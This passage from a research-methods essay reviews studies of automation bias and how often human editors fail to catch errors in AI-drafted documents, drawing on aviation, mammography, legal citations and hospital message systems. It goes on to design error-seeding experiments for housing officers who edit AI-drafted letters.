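People at work also have to explain their mistakes to somebody. Much of the research on whether this reduces automation bias comes from aviation. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes a typical task. Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

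The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students working without one. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though Skitka had told them that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. Afterwards the students estimated that the aid had been right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so excessive faith in it does not explain these errors.

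Accountability seems to help students who work with automated aids. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

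Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation could fail or mislead them. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

Pilots may already feel responsible, in which case an experimenter's instructions add little. Alternatively, careful pilots may report feeling accountable because they are careful, and the feeling itself may have no effect. Either way, a team that tests accountability on students could find a benefit that would not appear among experienced housing officers, who already sign their letters.

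### Long sessions and competing tasks

People watching for something rare tend to miss it more often as time passes, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth measured it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Participants watched a pointer for two hours as it moved round a dial in small steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each half-hour after that. Molloy and Parasuraman found a decline within half an hour in two of the three versions of their monitoring task.

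*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, concludes that people become complacent about an automated task when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. Skitka's students had a competing manual task, tracking a target with a joystick that needed constant attention. The aid did not help them track the target any better.

Officers editing letters should decline more slowly than people watching a dial, because they set their own pace, have something to do in every letter, and can take breaks. But one rent letter is much like the next, and an officer with a queue of callers is handling several tasks at once, as the review describes. Experiments would have to measure how quickly editors get worse at catching errors in AI drafts.

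The effect of fatigue is hard to isolate because, as a session goes on, officers also get more practice and see more correct drafts, which may build trust. To separate these causes, one group can edit 24 letters in two hours without stopping while another edits the same letters in four half-hour blocks with 20-minute breaks between them. Both groups get the same practice and see the same number of correct drafts, so if the group without breaks leaves in more errors at the end, fatigue is the likely reason. Comparing false corrections as well will show whether tired officers are worse at telling errors from correct facts or more reluctant to change anything.

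### How much clinicians say they check

People at work face real stakes, but also fatigue and interruptions. For *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, and its affiliated university between January and March 2026. Of the 126 respondents included in the analysis, 56 used generative AI, mostly ChatGPT, for clinical documents at least once a week. They used it above all for referral letters and discharge summaries, which other clinicians rely on to treat the patient.

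The possibility of injury to a patient was evidently not enough to make these regular users check everything. They estimated that they checked an average of 70.3% of the AI's outputs line by line before putting them in the record. Almost two-thirds (36 of 56) had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's care, 73% said they worried about factual errors, and their average trust in the AI's accuracy was 44 out of 100.

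The 70% is a self-estimate, and people tend to overstate how conscientious they are. Stoiacovici and colleagues did not watch anyone check a document or compare any document with its source. All respondents came from one centre, only 46% of the invited staff returned the questionnaire, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

Even a perfectly accurate 70% would not mean that 30% of errors get through. Clinicians can read a draft line by line and miss an error, and a draft that they don't check may not contain one. Suppose they catch 60% of the errors in the drafts they check and none in the rest. If errors are spread evenly, retention is:

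(0.7 × 40%) + (0.3 × 100%) = 58%

But clinicians may choose to check the drafts most likely to be wrong. If the 70% that they check contain 90% of the errors, retention falls to 46%:

(0.9 × 40%) + (0.1 × 100%) = 46%

Stoiacovici and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this kind of sensible selection from complacency.

Users who trusted the AI more reported checking less (a correlation of −0.31). Users who had found a serious error reported checking 74% of outputs, compared with 64% for those who had not. Finding an error may make people more careful, as it did in the spacecraft experiment, but people who check more outputs also find more errors. A survey taken at one point in time can't show which came first.

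Fear of legal liability may influence which clinicians edit AI drafts at a hospital. Half of the people who did not regularly use AI for documents feared liability, compared with a quarter of regular users. If fear keeps cautious clinicians away from AI, those who edit AI drafts at work are less cautious than the staff as a whole. An experiment that gives everyone an AI draft includes the cautious clinicians too, and may find a lower retention rate for that reason alone.

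### Fabricated citations in court

Chatbots sometimes invent court cases or attach one case's name to another's reference, and a lawyer who files such a citation can face a fine and a published reprimand. Searching a legal database exposes most of these errors. Yet in *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) counted more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the total is still growing.

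Penalties have not stopped this. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by the same researchers, quotes a court's February 2025 finding that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". Attorneys often explain that they didn't have time to check. A penalty also deters people only if they think about it while editing and expect to be caught.

High stakes do not guarantee checking, even for an error that is easy to verify. But the count includes people who represent themselves in court, and many of them either do not know that AI can invent cases or have no subscription to a legal database. Their filings are weak evidence of how carefully a trained person checks when a career is at risk. Lawyers' filings are stronger evidence, because lawyers have a duty to check and usually the means to do so. The number of lawyers filing fabricated citations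 is also rising.

The count can't provide a retention rate, because nobody knows how many fabricated citations people removed before filing. A rough calculation shows how widely the rate could vary. In a test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, fabricated 6.57% of its citations. If each citation is equally likely to be wrong, a draft with ten of them has about an even chance of containing at least one fabrication. US federal courts had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025. If 1% of these cases each had one such AI-drafted filing, about 3,200 drafts would have contained a fabrication, and 1,000 bad filings would mean that roughly 30% of the flawed drafts reached a court with a fabrication still in place. If 10% of cases had one, the same 1,000 filings would mean only about 3%.

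Both shares are guesses, and the other numbers are not fully comparable. The 1,000 filings come from several trackers, cover more than one year, and include only those that somebody caught. The growth in the total is also hard to interpret. Filers may be checking less, more of them may be using AI, or judges may have become better at spotting fabrications. The AI's behaviour has changed too. The newer models in the test put more citations in each document, and GPT-5.1 fabricated them more often than the best GPT-4o model from 2024, which did so 1.23% of the time.

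An error-seeding experiment with lawyers could supply the missing denominator, and Liu and colleagues have already made suitable material. To test software that checks citations, they took excerpts from real appeal briefs written before 2022 and planted errors in half of them, including nonexistent cases, wrong page numbers and altered quotations. Participants would need the databases they use at work, because free ones often leave out the official page numbering. That was the main reason a GPT-5 system that could search for sources caught only 18% of the wrong page numbers, although it caught every nonexistent case.

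### Varying the pressure in an experiment

A team can randomly assign participants to different levels of the pressures it can control, but it can't put a tenant's home at risk to see whether officers read more carefully.

| What varies | Lower pressure | Higher pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A flat fee | A large bonus for correct letters, or a deduction from it for each retained error |
| Responsibility | The letter comes from "the housing team" | The officer's name is on the letter, and the officer must explain it to a supervisor |
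| Time | As long as the officer likes | The average time per letter in the office |
| Session length | 30 minutes | Two hours or more |
| Other work | None | Tenants' questions arrive during editing and need a reply |

Telling officers "You will lose £2 for every error you leave in" reveals that the letters contain errors, so the team would be testing a warning and a penalty together. It also gives officers a reason to delete any sentence they are unsure about. It would be better to tell them that they will earn a bonus if the finished letter is complete and agrees with the file. Both groups can read the same sentence, except for the amount, which is 50p for one group and £100 for the other.

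A housing office could base each officer's £100 bonus on one of 20 letters, chosen at random. Enke and colleagues did the same with one of two questions. Officers wouldn't know which letter counted, so they would have a reason to check every one carefully. If the high-stakes group had 60 officers and half of the chosen letters were correct, the bonuses would cost about £3,000.

If the researchers make officers accountable by telling them they will discuss their letters with a supervisor, that meeting should take place. Officers in the comparison group could meet a supervisor about something else, so that both groups expect a conversation. When officers also answer tenants' questions as a second task, the researchers should score that task too, because some officers will ignore the questions to keep checking the letters carefully, which they couldn't do for long at work.

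Varying two pressures together can show whether one depends on the other. Suppose a team randomly assigns officers to a small or large bonus and to a relaxed or tight time limit, with these invented results:

| | Small bonus | Large bonus | Effect of the large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed time limit | 40% retained | 25% retained | −15 points |
| Tight time limit | 55% retained | 53% retained | −2 points |

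A team that tested only the relaxed time limit would conclude that higher stakes prevent many errors. At the office's real pace, the stakes make almost no difference, because officers who want to check don't have time. The office would do better to give them fewer letters than to threaten them with discipline.

Detecting such a pattern takes many participants. With 60 officers in each of the four groups and six planted errors per officer, the margin of error on the difference between the two bonus effects is about ±14 points, slightly more than the 13-point difference in this example. Narrowing it to ±10 points takes 480 officers in total. A team with fewer participants would do better to give everyone the time limit, session length and interruptions that officers normally face, and vary only the stakes.

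## Does laboratory retention predict retention in real work?

A housing office that runs an error-seeding experiment wants to learn about the letters its officers send on ordinary days. It might expect the retention rate to be the same, so that officers who leave in 40% of the planted errors in the laboratory also leave in about 40% of the AI's errors at work. It might expect only the ranking to be the same, so that the people or kinds of error with the highest retention in the laboratory also have the highest at work. Or it might expect a change to have the same effect, so that a checklist that cuts retention by ten percentage points in the laboratory does the same at work.

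A laboratory can get one of these right and the others wrong, as some invented figures show.

| Planted error | Laboratory, no checklist | Laboratory, checklist | Work, no checklist | Work, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong deadline | 20% | 10% | 40% | 30% |
| Missing right to appeal | 50% | 30% | 70% | 67% |

Without a checklist, the laboratory retention rates are 20 points too low for both errors, but they rank the errors correctly. Officers overlook the missing right to appeal more often than the wrong deadline in both settings. The laboratory estimate of the checklist's effect is also correct for wrong deadlines, but for the missing right to appeal it is 20 points when the real benefit is three. The office could use these results to decide which error to cover in training, but not to estimate how many tenants receive a bad letter.

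The closest direct tests of such predictions come from breast cancer screening, where researchers have had the same people read the same kinds of mammogram in a clinic and in a laboratory.

### Three comparisons from mammography

The study most like an error-seeding experiment is *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), which added 50 mammograms with a cancer and 50 without to a hospital's screening queue over nine months. Each test case had a fictitious name and records and went to one of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported recognising a test case. The extra cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a three-hour laboratory session, where the share was 50%.

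| | Clinic | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The difference was statistically significant for missed cancers but not for false alarms. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, so those seven were not especially hard to see. But the clinic's 30% miss rate comes from only 50 readings, so the true rate could be anywhere from 19% to 44%.

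In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists read mammograms in the laboratory, some new to them and some they had previously read in the clinic. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic. They also differed less from one another there, so a laboratory may exaggerate how much some people outperform others.

A third study found fairly similar decisions in the two settings. In *Screening Mammography*, Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) asked ten expert readers in Australia to each reread 200 mammograms they had reported on themselves during the previous five years. Five of the readers read their set once at their usual workplace and once in a laboratory that resembled it. Agreement between the new and original decisions, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.72 at the workplace and 0.73 in the laboratory, so changing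 rooms made hardly any difference. When a separate group read one test set twice under identical conditions, their agreement with themselves was 0.77.

These figures make the agreement seem closer than it was, because with two readings W is 0.5 when the readings are unrelated and 1 when they rank the cases identically. A W of 0.72 is equivalent to a rank correlation of about 0.44, and 0.77 to about 0.54. A test therefore predicted a reader's clinical decisions almost as well as it predicted the same reader's decisions on a repeat of the test, but neither prediction was very accurate.

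### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement probably comes from prevalence. Evans and colleagues compared a clinic where cancer was rare with a laboratory where half of the cases had it, and people report fewer targets when targets are rare, as in the luggage-search experiments. But the radiologists' greater reluctance to report cancer in the clinic may not explain the whole gap. Their sensitivity (d′ in signal detection theory) was about 1.37 in the clinic and 1.79 in the laboratory. If they had only become more willing to report cancer, they would have missed about 23% of cancers at the laboratory's false alarm rate of 27%, but they missed 12%. They may also have looked more carefully in the laboratory, although the sample is too small to be sure.

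The choice of outcome measure also matters. Evans and colleagues emphasise missed cancers, while Gur and colleagues judged performance on both cancers and healthy cases. Suppose 1,000 women attend screening and three have cancer. At the error rates in the table, radiologists would find about 0.5 more cancers if they behaved as they did in the laboratory rather than in the clinic, but they would also recall about 70 more healthy women. Whether that counts as better performance depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to recall a healthy woman.

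Gur's radiologists also had different information in the clinic and the laboratory. Soh and colleagues point out that the radiologists had computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas, only in the clinic. That alone could have made the clinic results better. Evans and colleagues' test cases did include such marks.

Enrichment, the practice of adding extra cancers or difficult cases to a test, can distort a comparison between test and clinical performance even if readers behave the same in both settings. Soh and colleagues aimed to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had found in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, which fixes the clinical score on that set at 50%. If a reader normally finds 80% of cancers and misses the rest at random, they will find about 16 of the 20 on a second reading, and the test will seem to have raised their performance by 30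 percentage points. Soh and colleagues did find that test scores tended to be higher than clinical ones. An editing experiment has the same problem if researchers test officers in a laboratory on errors that those officers missed at work.

A laboratory can therefore overestimate or underestimate performance at work. An absolute prediction also failed in Dutch breast screening. *Evaluation of reader performance during interpretation of breast cancer screening* (Sechopoulos, Abbey and colleagues, 2022) describes an influential laboratory study which predicted that recalling 2% of women would find 4.52 cancers per 1,000. In 2011 the programme recalled 2.14% and found 6.3 per 1,000, about 40% more than predicted. Laboratory conditions may partly explain the difference, but the programme had also recently switched to digital images.

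Tests have done somewhat better at predicting how people rank against each other in real work. In *The Relationship between Mammography Readers' Real-Life Performance and Performance in a Test* (2020), Chen, James and colleagues report that readers with unusually poor scores on a British test found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in real screening, compared with 7.9 for other readers. The test identified a weaker group, but the difference was too small to judge an individual fairly on the test alone.

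How well a test predicts performance in real work also depends on which score researchers use. In *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024) followed 41 Australian breast-screen readers from two years before their first test to two years after it. The share of cancers that readers found in the test correlated strongly with the change in their real detection rate (0.69), while a measure of overall accuracy did not (0.07). But the readers who improved had started with lower detection rates than the others, and some of them would probably have improved without a test.

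None of these studies measured the effect of the same change, such as a new checklist, in both settings, so they provide no evidence on whether the third kind of prediction works.

### From reading images to editing text

In both cancer screening and the editing of AI drafts, trained people look for rare problems in material that is mostly fine, but serious errors in AI drafts are more common than cancers. In the scribe pilot, 5% of notes had a serious error, and in the patient-message simulation, 22% of drafts were flawed. That gap is much smaller than the one in Evans's study, where prevalence was 1% in the clinic and 50% in the laboratory. If prevalence caused most of the extra misses in the clinic, retention should rise less from laboratory to office than misses rose in Evans's study.

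Other differences could make the gap larger. A radiologist has the evidence on the screen, while an officer has to open the tenant's file to check a deadline and can skip this on a busy day. If the draft leaves out the right to appeal, nothing in the letter shows that it is missing. The officer also starts with a fluent draft that they could send unchanged. Mammography therefore provides good methods for comparing the two settings and a reason to expect that the gap may be large, but we can't use it to estimate the size or direction of the gap for editing.

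Comparing studies of different systems doesn't solve this problem. *For the record* gives figures for errors in speech-recognition notes before and after human review. If both are shares of notes, they suggest that about 12% of flawed notes were still flawed after review. In the patient-message simulation, the share was two-thirds. But software that mishears a word often produces a sentence that makes no sense, whereas the errors in the simulation read smoothly. That alone could explain the gap, even if people check equally carefully in both settings.

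### What deployments of AI drafts show

Hospitals that use AI drafts keep records of what staff did with them. The largest analyses of these records mostly cover systems from 2023 and 2024, and newer models probably make fewer errors. The analyses still show which measurements are missing.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) studied replies at Stanford Health Care from October 2024 to January 2025. They used a language model to look for errors in 1,570 drafts, giving it up to five similar past exchanges as a guide.

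| | Drafts | Errors found | Errors per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts that clinicians used | 132 | 36 | 0.27 |
| Drafts that clinicians discarded | 1,438 | 989 | 0.69 |

Clinicians may have recognised the worse drafts and discarded them. Alternatively, simple messages may lead to better drafts and also make clinicians more willing to use them. The errors in used drafts included relatively more missed escalations of care and omitted safety advice, which would fit the idea that omissions are harder to notice. But the used drafts contained only 36 errors, so these differences amount to one or two errors.

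The Stanford figures do not include a retention rate, because the model checked the drafts and not the replies that clinicians sent. A clinician who used a draft may have corrected every error in it. The model was also unreliable. In a sample of 100 drafts, it found errors in 36, while a physician found errors in 57. However, the archive contains the patient's message, the draft and the final reply for each exchange. Researchers could ask physicians to find the errors in the used drafts and then check whether each error remains in the reply.

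Discarding a draft usually removes its errors, so the retention rate depends on which drafts researchers count. Even if clinicians had corrected nothing in the 132 drafts they used, only 36 of the 1,025 errors, or 3.5%, would have reached patients through those drafts. If they had missed two-thirds, as in the patient-message simulation, the figure would be 2.3%. For a patient whose clinician did use a draft, though, two-thirds is the rate that matters. (A clinician who reads a bad draft and then starts again may also repeat its mistake, and these calculations leave that out.)

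Clinicians at a New York health system also left most drafts unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal and colleagues, 2025) analysed the logs of 75 professionals from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that they chose to start with the draft 19.4% of the time. Improvements to the system's instructions raised this rate from 12% to 20%. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that the clinicians preferred shorter, more readable and more informative drafts. The logs record when someone clicked "Start with Draft", but not whether the draft was wrong or whether the person fixed it.

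How often clinicians use AI drafts varies a lot between hospitals. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, report that clinicians at a hospital outside the English-speaking world used the draft as a template 58% of the time. When they kept more than a tenth of the draft, about 86% of its words ended up in the reply. If clinicians at both hospitals left the same share of errors in the drafts they used, far more errors would reach patients there than in New York. An experiment that forces everyone to edit the draft can't predict this difference, so participants should be as free to discard the draft as they are at work.

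*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a much larger analysis from Dartmouth, collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians from 2020 to 2024. It used about 144,000 to train models and a few hundred others to test them. The models drafted replies to messages that clinicians had already answered. No one edited these drafts. Instead, another model estimated how much a clinician would need to add or delete to turn each one into the clinician's actual reply. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes the subject as a portal that uses AI to draft replies, but the paper explains that the hospital network could not use its models for live messages.

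The best score, from a 2025 model, was 0.26 out of 1, which the researchers interpret as a 26% reduction in editing. One clinician's reply, used as the draft for another clinician, scored 0.24. Most of the "edits" are therefore differences between two acceptable replies, and the analysis cannot show how many errors the drafts contained or how many would survive editing.

It can still help researchers choose which errors to plant. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while small models without special training or instructions did so in 2%. In one case, a woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI suggested changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. Leaving out a question like this would be a realistic error to plant.

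The largest field study of finished documents, *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025), followed radiologists at a 12-hospital system. It compared 11,980 X-ray reports they wrote using AI drafts with 11,980 they had written earlier without drafts. Reporting took 15.5% less time with drafts. Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started from a draft, and found no significant difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists later added corrections to 17 reports written with drafts and 16 written without them.

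These results are reassuring about the finished reports, but they don't show the retention rate because nobody counted the errors in the drafts. If 2% of drafts had a serious error and radiologists left in half of these errors, 1% of the finished reports would be wrong. The result would be the same if 20% of drafts had an error and radiologists left in 5% of them. Switching to a less accurate model would be much riskier for a hospital in the first case, because half of the additional errors would reach the finished reports rather than 5%.

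The comparison of finished reports also has limits. Huang and colleagues did not assign drafts at random, and the reviewers of the 800 reports were unanimous only 61% of the time. A mistake is corrected later only if somebody notices it. There were also so few corrections that the true correction rate with drafts could be half or twice the rate without them.

### Reweighting the laboratory results

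Field data can improve a laboratory estimate even if they do not include a retention rate. Researchers who know how often an AI makes each kind of error can weight the laboratory rates accordingly, as in the earlier example of obvious and subtle errors:

R = Σ w_k R_k

Here R_k is the laboratory retention rate for errors of kind k, w_k is the share of the AI's native errors that are of that kind, and Σ sums the products over all kinds. The shares must add up to 1.

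Suppose a team plants 100 errors of each kind in rent letters, and an audit of real drafts then shows that most errors that were not planted are omissions.

| Kind of error | Laboratory retention (R_k) | Share of native errors (w_k) | w_k × R_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 20% | 0.15 | 3% |
| Unsupported addition | 30% | 0.10 | 3% |
| Omission | 60% | 0.65 | 39% |
| Wrong inference | 50% | 0.10 | 5% |
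| Total | | 1.00 | 50% |

The laboratory average is 40%, with each kind of error counting equally because the team planted equal numbers of each. The reweighted rate is 50%, but it is less precise because it relies heavily on the 100 omissions. If the results are independent, the margin of error grows from about ±4.5 points to ±6.5. A team that knows the mix in advance can reduce the margin to about ±4.7 points with the same 400 errors by planting 260 omissions, 60 wrong facts and 40 of each other kind.

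The weights should come from experts who compare drafts with their source material, rather than from a log of edits, which shows only what editors noticed. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that, in notes from 200 real visits, clinicians most often changed orders, such as laboratory tests. The AI may often get orders wrong, or clinicians may check orders with particular care. If officers rarely notice omissions, weights from an edit log would make omissions look rare, and the reweighted rate would be too low.

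If the office wants to know what happens to the drafts that officers use, the experts should audit those too, because the Stanford data suggest that used and discarded drafts contain different errors.

Reweighting corrects only the mix of errors. A planted omission may still be easier or harder to notice than a native one. The laboratory may also have more errors per session, different editors, lower stakes or less fatigue, and any of these could change every R_k at once. In Evans's study, the odds of missing a cancer were about three times as high in the clinic as in the laboratory. If ordinary work raised officers' odds of missing an error by the same factor, the reweighted 50% would become 76%, and if it lowered them by that factor, 50% would become 24%. Nobody knows which figure is closer for editing, and the only way to find out is to measure retention at work.

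### Planting errors in live work

Airports already plant test items in live work by projecting fake weapons onto X-rays of luggage, a practice called threat image projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* found that officers at one European airport detected 88% of the projected weapons. Under European Union rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to screening.

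The detection rate is informative only if the pictures are realistic. In a sample rated by 51 officers at the airport, 34% of the images showed a placement or alignment fault, such as a weapon that seemed to go through the heel of a shoe, or an unlikely scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images in which the weapon lay among loose items in a tray, but 8% of those with a bag or suitcase. Officers who learn to spot the faults may do better on the test than they would with a real weapon. Likewise, editors may do better on a test than in real work if the planted sentences don't match the rest of the letter.

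A projected gun can't hurt anyone, but a wrong deadline in a real letter can. A housing office that plants errors in live drafts therefore needs a block that stops every seeded letter before it reaches a tenant:

1. The software picks a few non-urgent letters at random, saves the clean draft, and gives the officer the seeded one.
2. It marks the letter's record as seeded, where the officer can't see the mark.
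3. When the officer presses "send", the software saves the edited letter for scoring and holds it.
4. A colleague who knows about the study compares the letter with the clean draft, removes any remaining planted error and releases the letter the same day.

The block must depend on the mark rather than the wording, which the officer may have changed. It must also cover printing, copying and saving to the tenant's file, where another officer might rely on the wrong deadline. If the software cannot determine whether a letter is seeded, it should hold the letter.

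Fictitious cases are safer. Evans and colleagues invented the identities of their test patients and blocked the cases from being officially interpreted, so a missed cancer in the study could not affect anyone's treatment. A housing office could do the same with invented tenants, if their files look real. Fictitious cases work less well for AI scribes, because a physician knows whether a consultation took place.

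If officers leave the error in half of 720 seeded letters, and even a good block fails for one letter in 200, about two tenants will receive a wrong deadline that researchers put there. A tenant given an appeal deadline that is two weeks off could lose their home, so an ethics committee might reasonably allow only fictitious tenants. For urgent medical messages, even a short delay could cause harm.

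Live planting also has drawbacks for the officers. Evans and colleagues obtained written consent from their radiologists in advance, and a housing office could ask officers to agree to occasional test letters over the coming year. Consent acts as a mild warning, which may lower retention, but the effect will probably fade if test letters are rare. Officers may also fear that managers will use the results against them. Airports use such results to decide who needs retraining, but a research team can promise to keep individual scores from managers. Officers who discover that somebody tampered with their drafts may also stop trusting the drafting software, so correct drafts would save them less time.

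It is harder to give feedback to housing officers than to airport security officers, who learn immediately whether they caught a projected weapon. If housing officers learned about each planted error, they would check later letters more carefully, and the study would no longer measure ordinary work. The colleague who releases the letters should therefore correct any planted errors the officer missed, without telling the officer until the study ends.

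Researchers can collect other measurements during live work without planting errors. Sechopoulos and colleagues gave 21 Dutch radiologists a tablet on which they rated how likely each mammogram was to show cancer, and collected 42,215 ratings during normal screening. In a pilot, giving the ratings slowed the work by about 8%. Officers could similarly rate their confidence in each letter, which would show whether they had doubts about the errors they left in. But being asked for a rating might prompt them to check, so only some officers should be asked.

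### A study in both settings

To find out whether laboratory retention predicts retention at work, researchers need to test the same people on the same kinds of error in both places. A suitable study might include 60 planted errors, 15 of each of the four kinds in the reweighting example, and 120 officers who already use the drafting software.

| | Laboratory | Ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Letters per officer | 40 over one day | About 600 over three months |
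| Planted errors per officer | 6 | 6 |
| Share of letters with a planted error | 15% | 1% |
| What happens to seeded letters | Nobody sends them | The block holds them |

Each officer gets 12 of the 60 errors, six in each setting. The team draws them at random, so that every error appears in both settings but no officer sees the same one twice. This avoids the selection problem in Soh's study, because no one chooses an error based on whether the officer missed it before. Half of the officers start in the laboratory and half with the live period, and the team explains the planted errors only after both are over.

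Officers should have the same files, notice about AI mistakes and option to discard the draft in the laboratory and at work. The team can then report retention twice, once for all the seeded drafts it offered and once for those that officers used. It doesn't need to replicate the office, since Soh and colleagues found almost the same agreement in a workplace as in a laboratory.

Errors are more frequent in the laboratory session than in ordinary work. To check whether this affects retention, the team can put at least 20 clean letters before each officer's first planted error and compare how often officers leave that error in with the live results. If they leave it in about as often as they leave in errors at work, but catch later ones more often, the higher frequency probably explains why officers catch more errors in the laboratory than at work. With one result from each of 120 officers,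 the margin of error on the first-error rate is about ±9 percentage points.

The design can test all three kinds of prediction, but with very different precision. As in the earlier calculations, suppose that retention is about 40% and that results from the same officer in the same setting correlate at 0.2.

For the absolute rate, the margin of error on the difference between laboratory and work is between ±4.5 and ±7 points. It is smallest if officers who are careful in the laboratory are equally careful at work, because differences between people then cancel out. The team should decide beforehand how large a difference would make the laboratory misleading, perhaps ten points. A measured difference of three points with a margin of six would then count as a success, since the true difference is unlikely to exceed nine. A difference of eight points with the same margin would leave the question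 open. A "not significant" difference isn't enough to show that the laboratory predicts real work, because a small study could miss a large difference.

Ranking the four kinds of error is feasible, because each setting provides 180 results per kind. Ranking the officers is harder. A score based on six errors contains a lot of luck. With m and ρ defined as for the design effect, its reliability is:

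reliability = mρ ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ] = (6 × 0.2) ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.2) = 0.6

Even if every officer were exactly as careful at work as in the laboratory, the correlation between the two sets of scores would be only about 0.6. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the scores' reliability, if it is the same in both settings. An observed correlation of 0.3 would then correspond to a true correlation of 0.5. But with 120 officers, the true value could be anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.8, so the office should not use laboratory scores to decide which officers need supervision.

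To test the effect of a change, the team can give a random half of the officers a checklist in both settings and compare its benefit in each. The margin of error on the difference between the two benefits is ±9 to ±14 points, too wide to tell a checklist that works in both settings from one that works only in the laboratory. Narrowing it to ±5 points would take 400 to 1,000 officers. One housing office could therefore check its absolute rate, but several would have to pool their officers to find out whether a checklist helps as much at work as in the laboratory.
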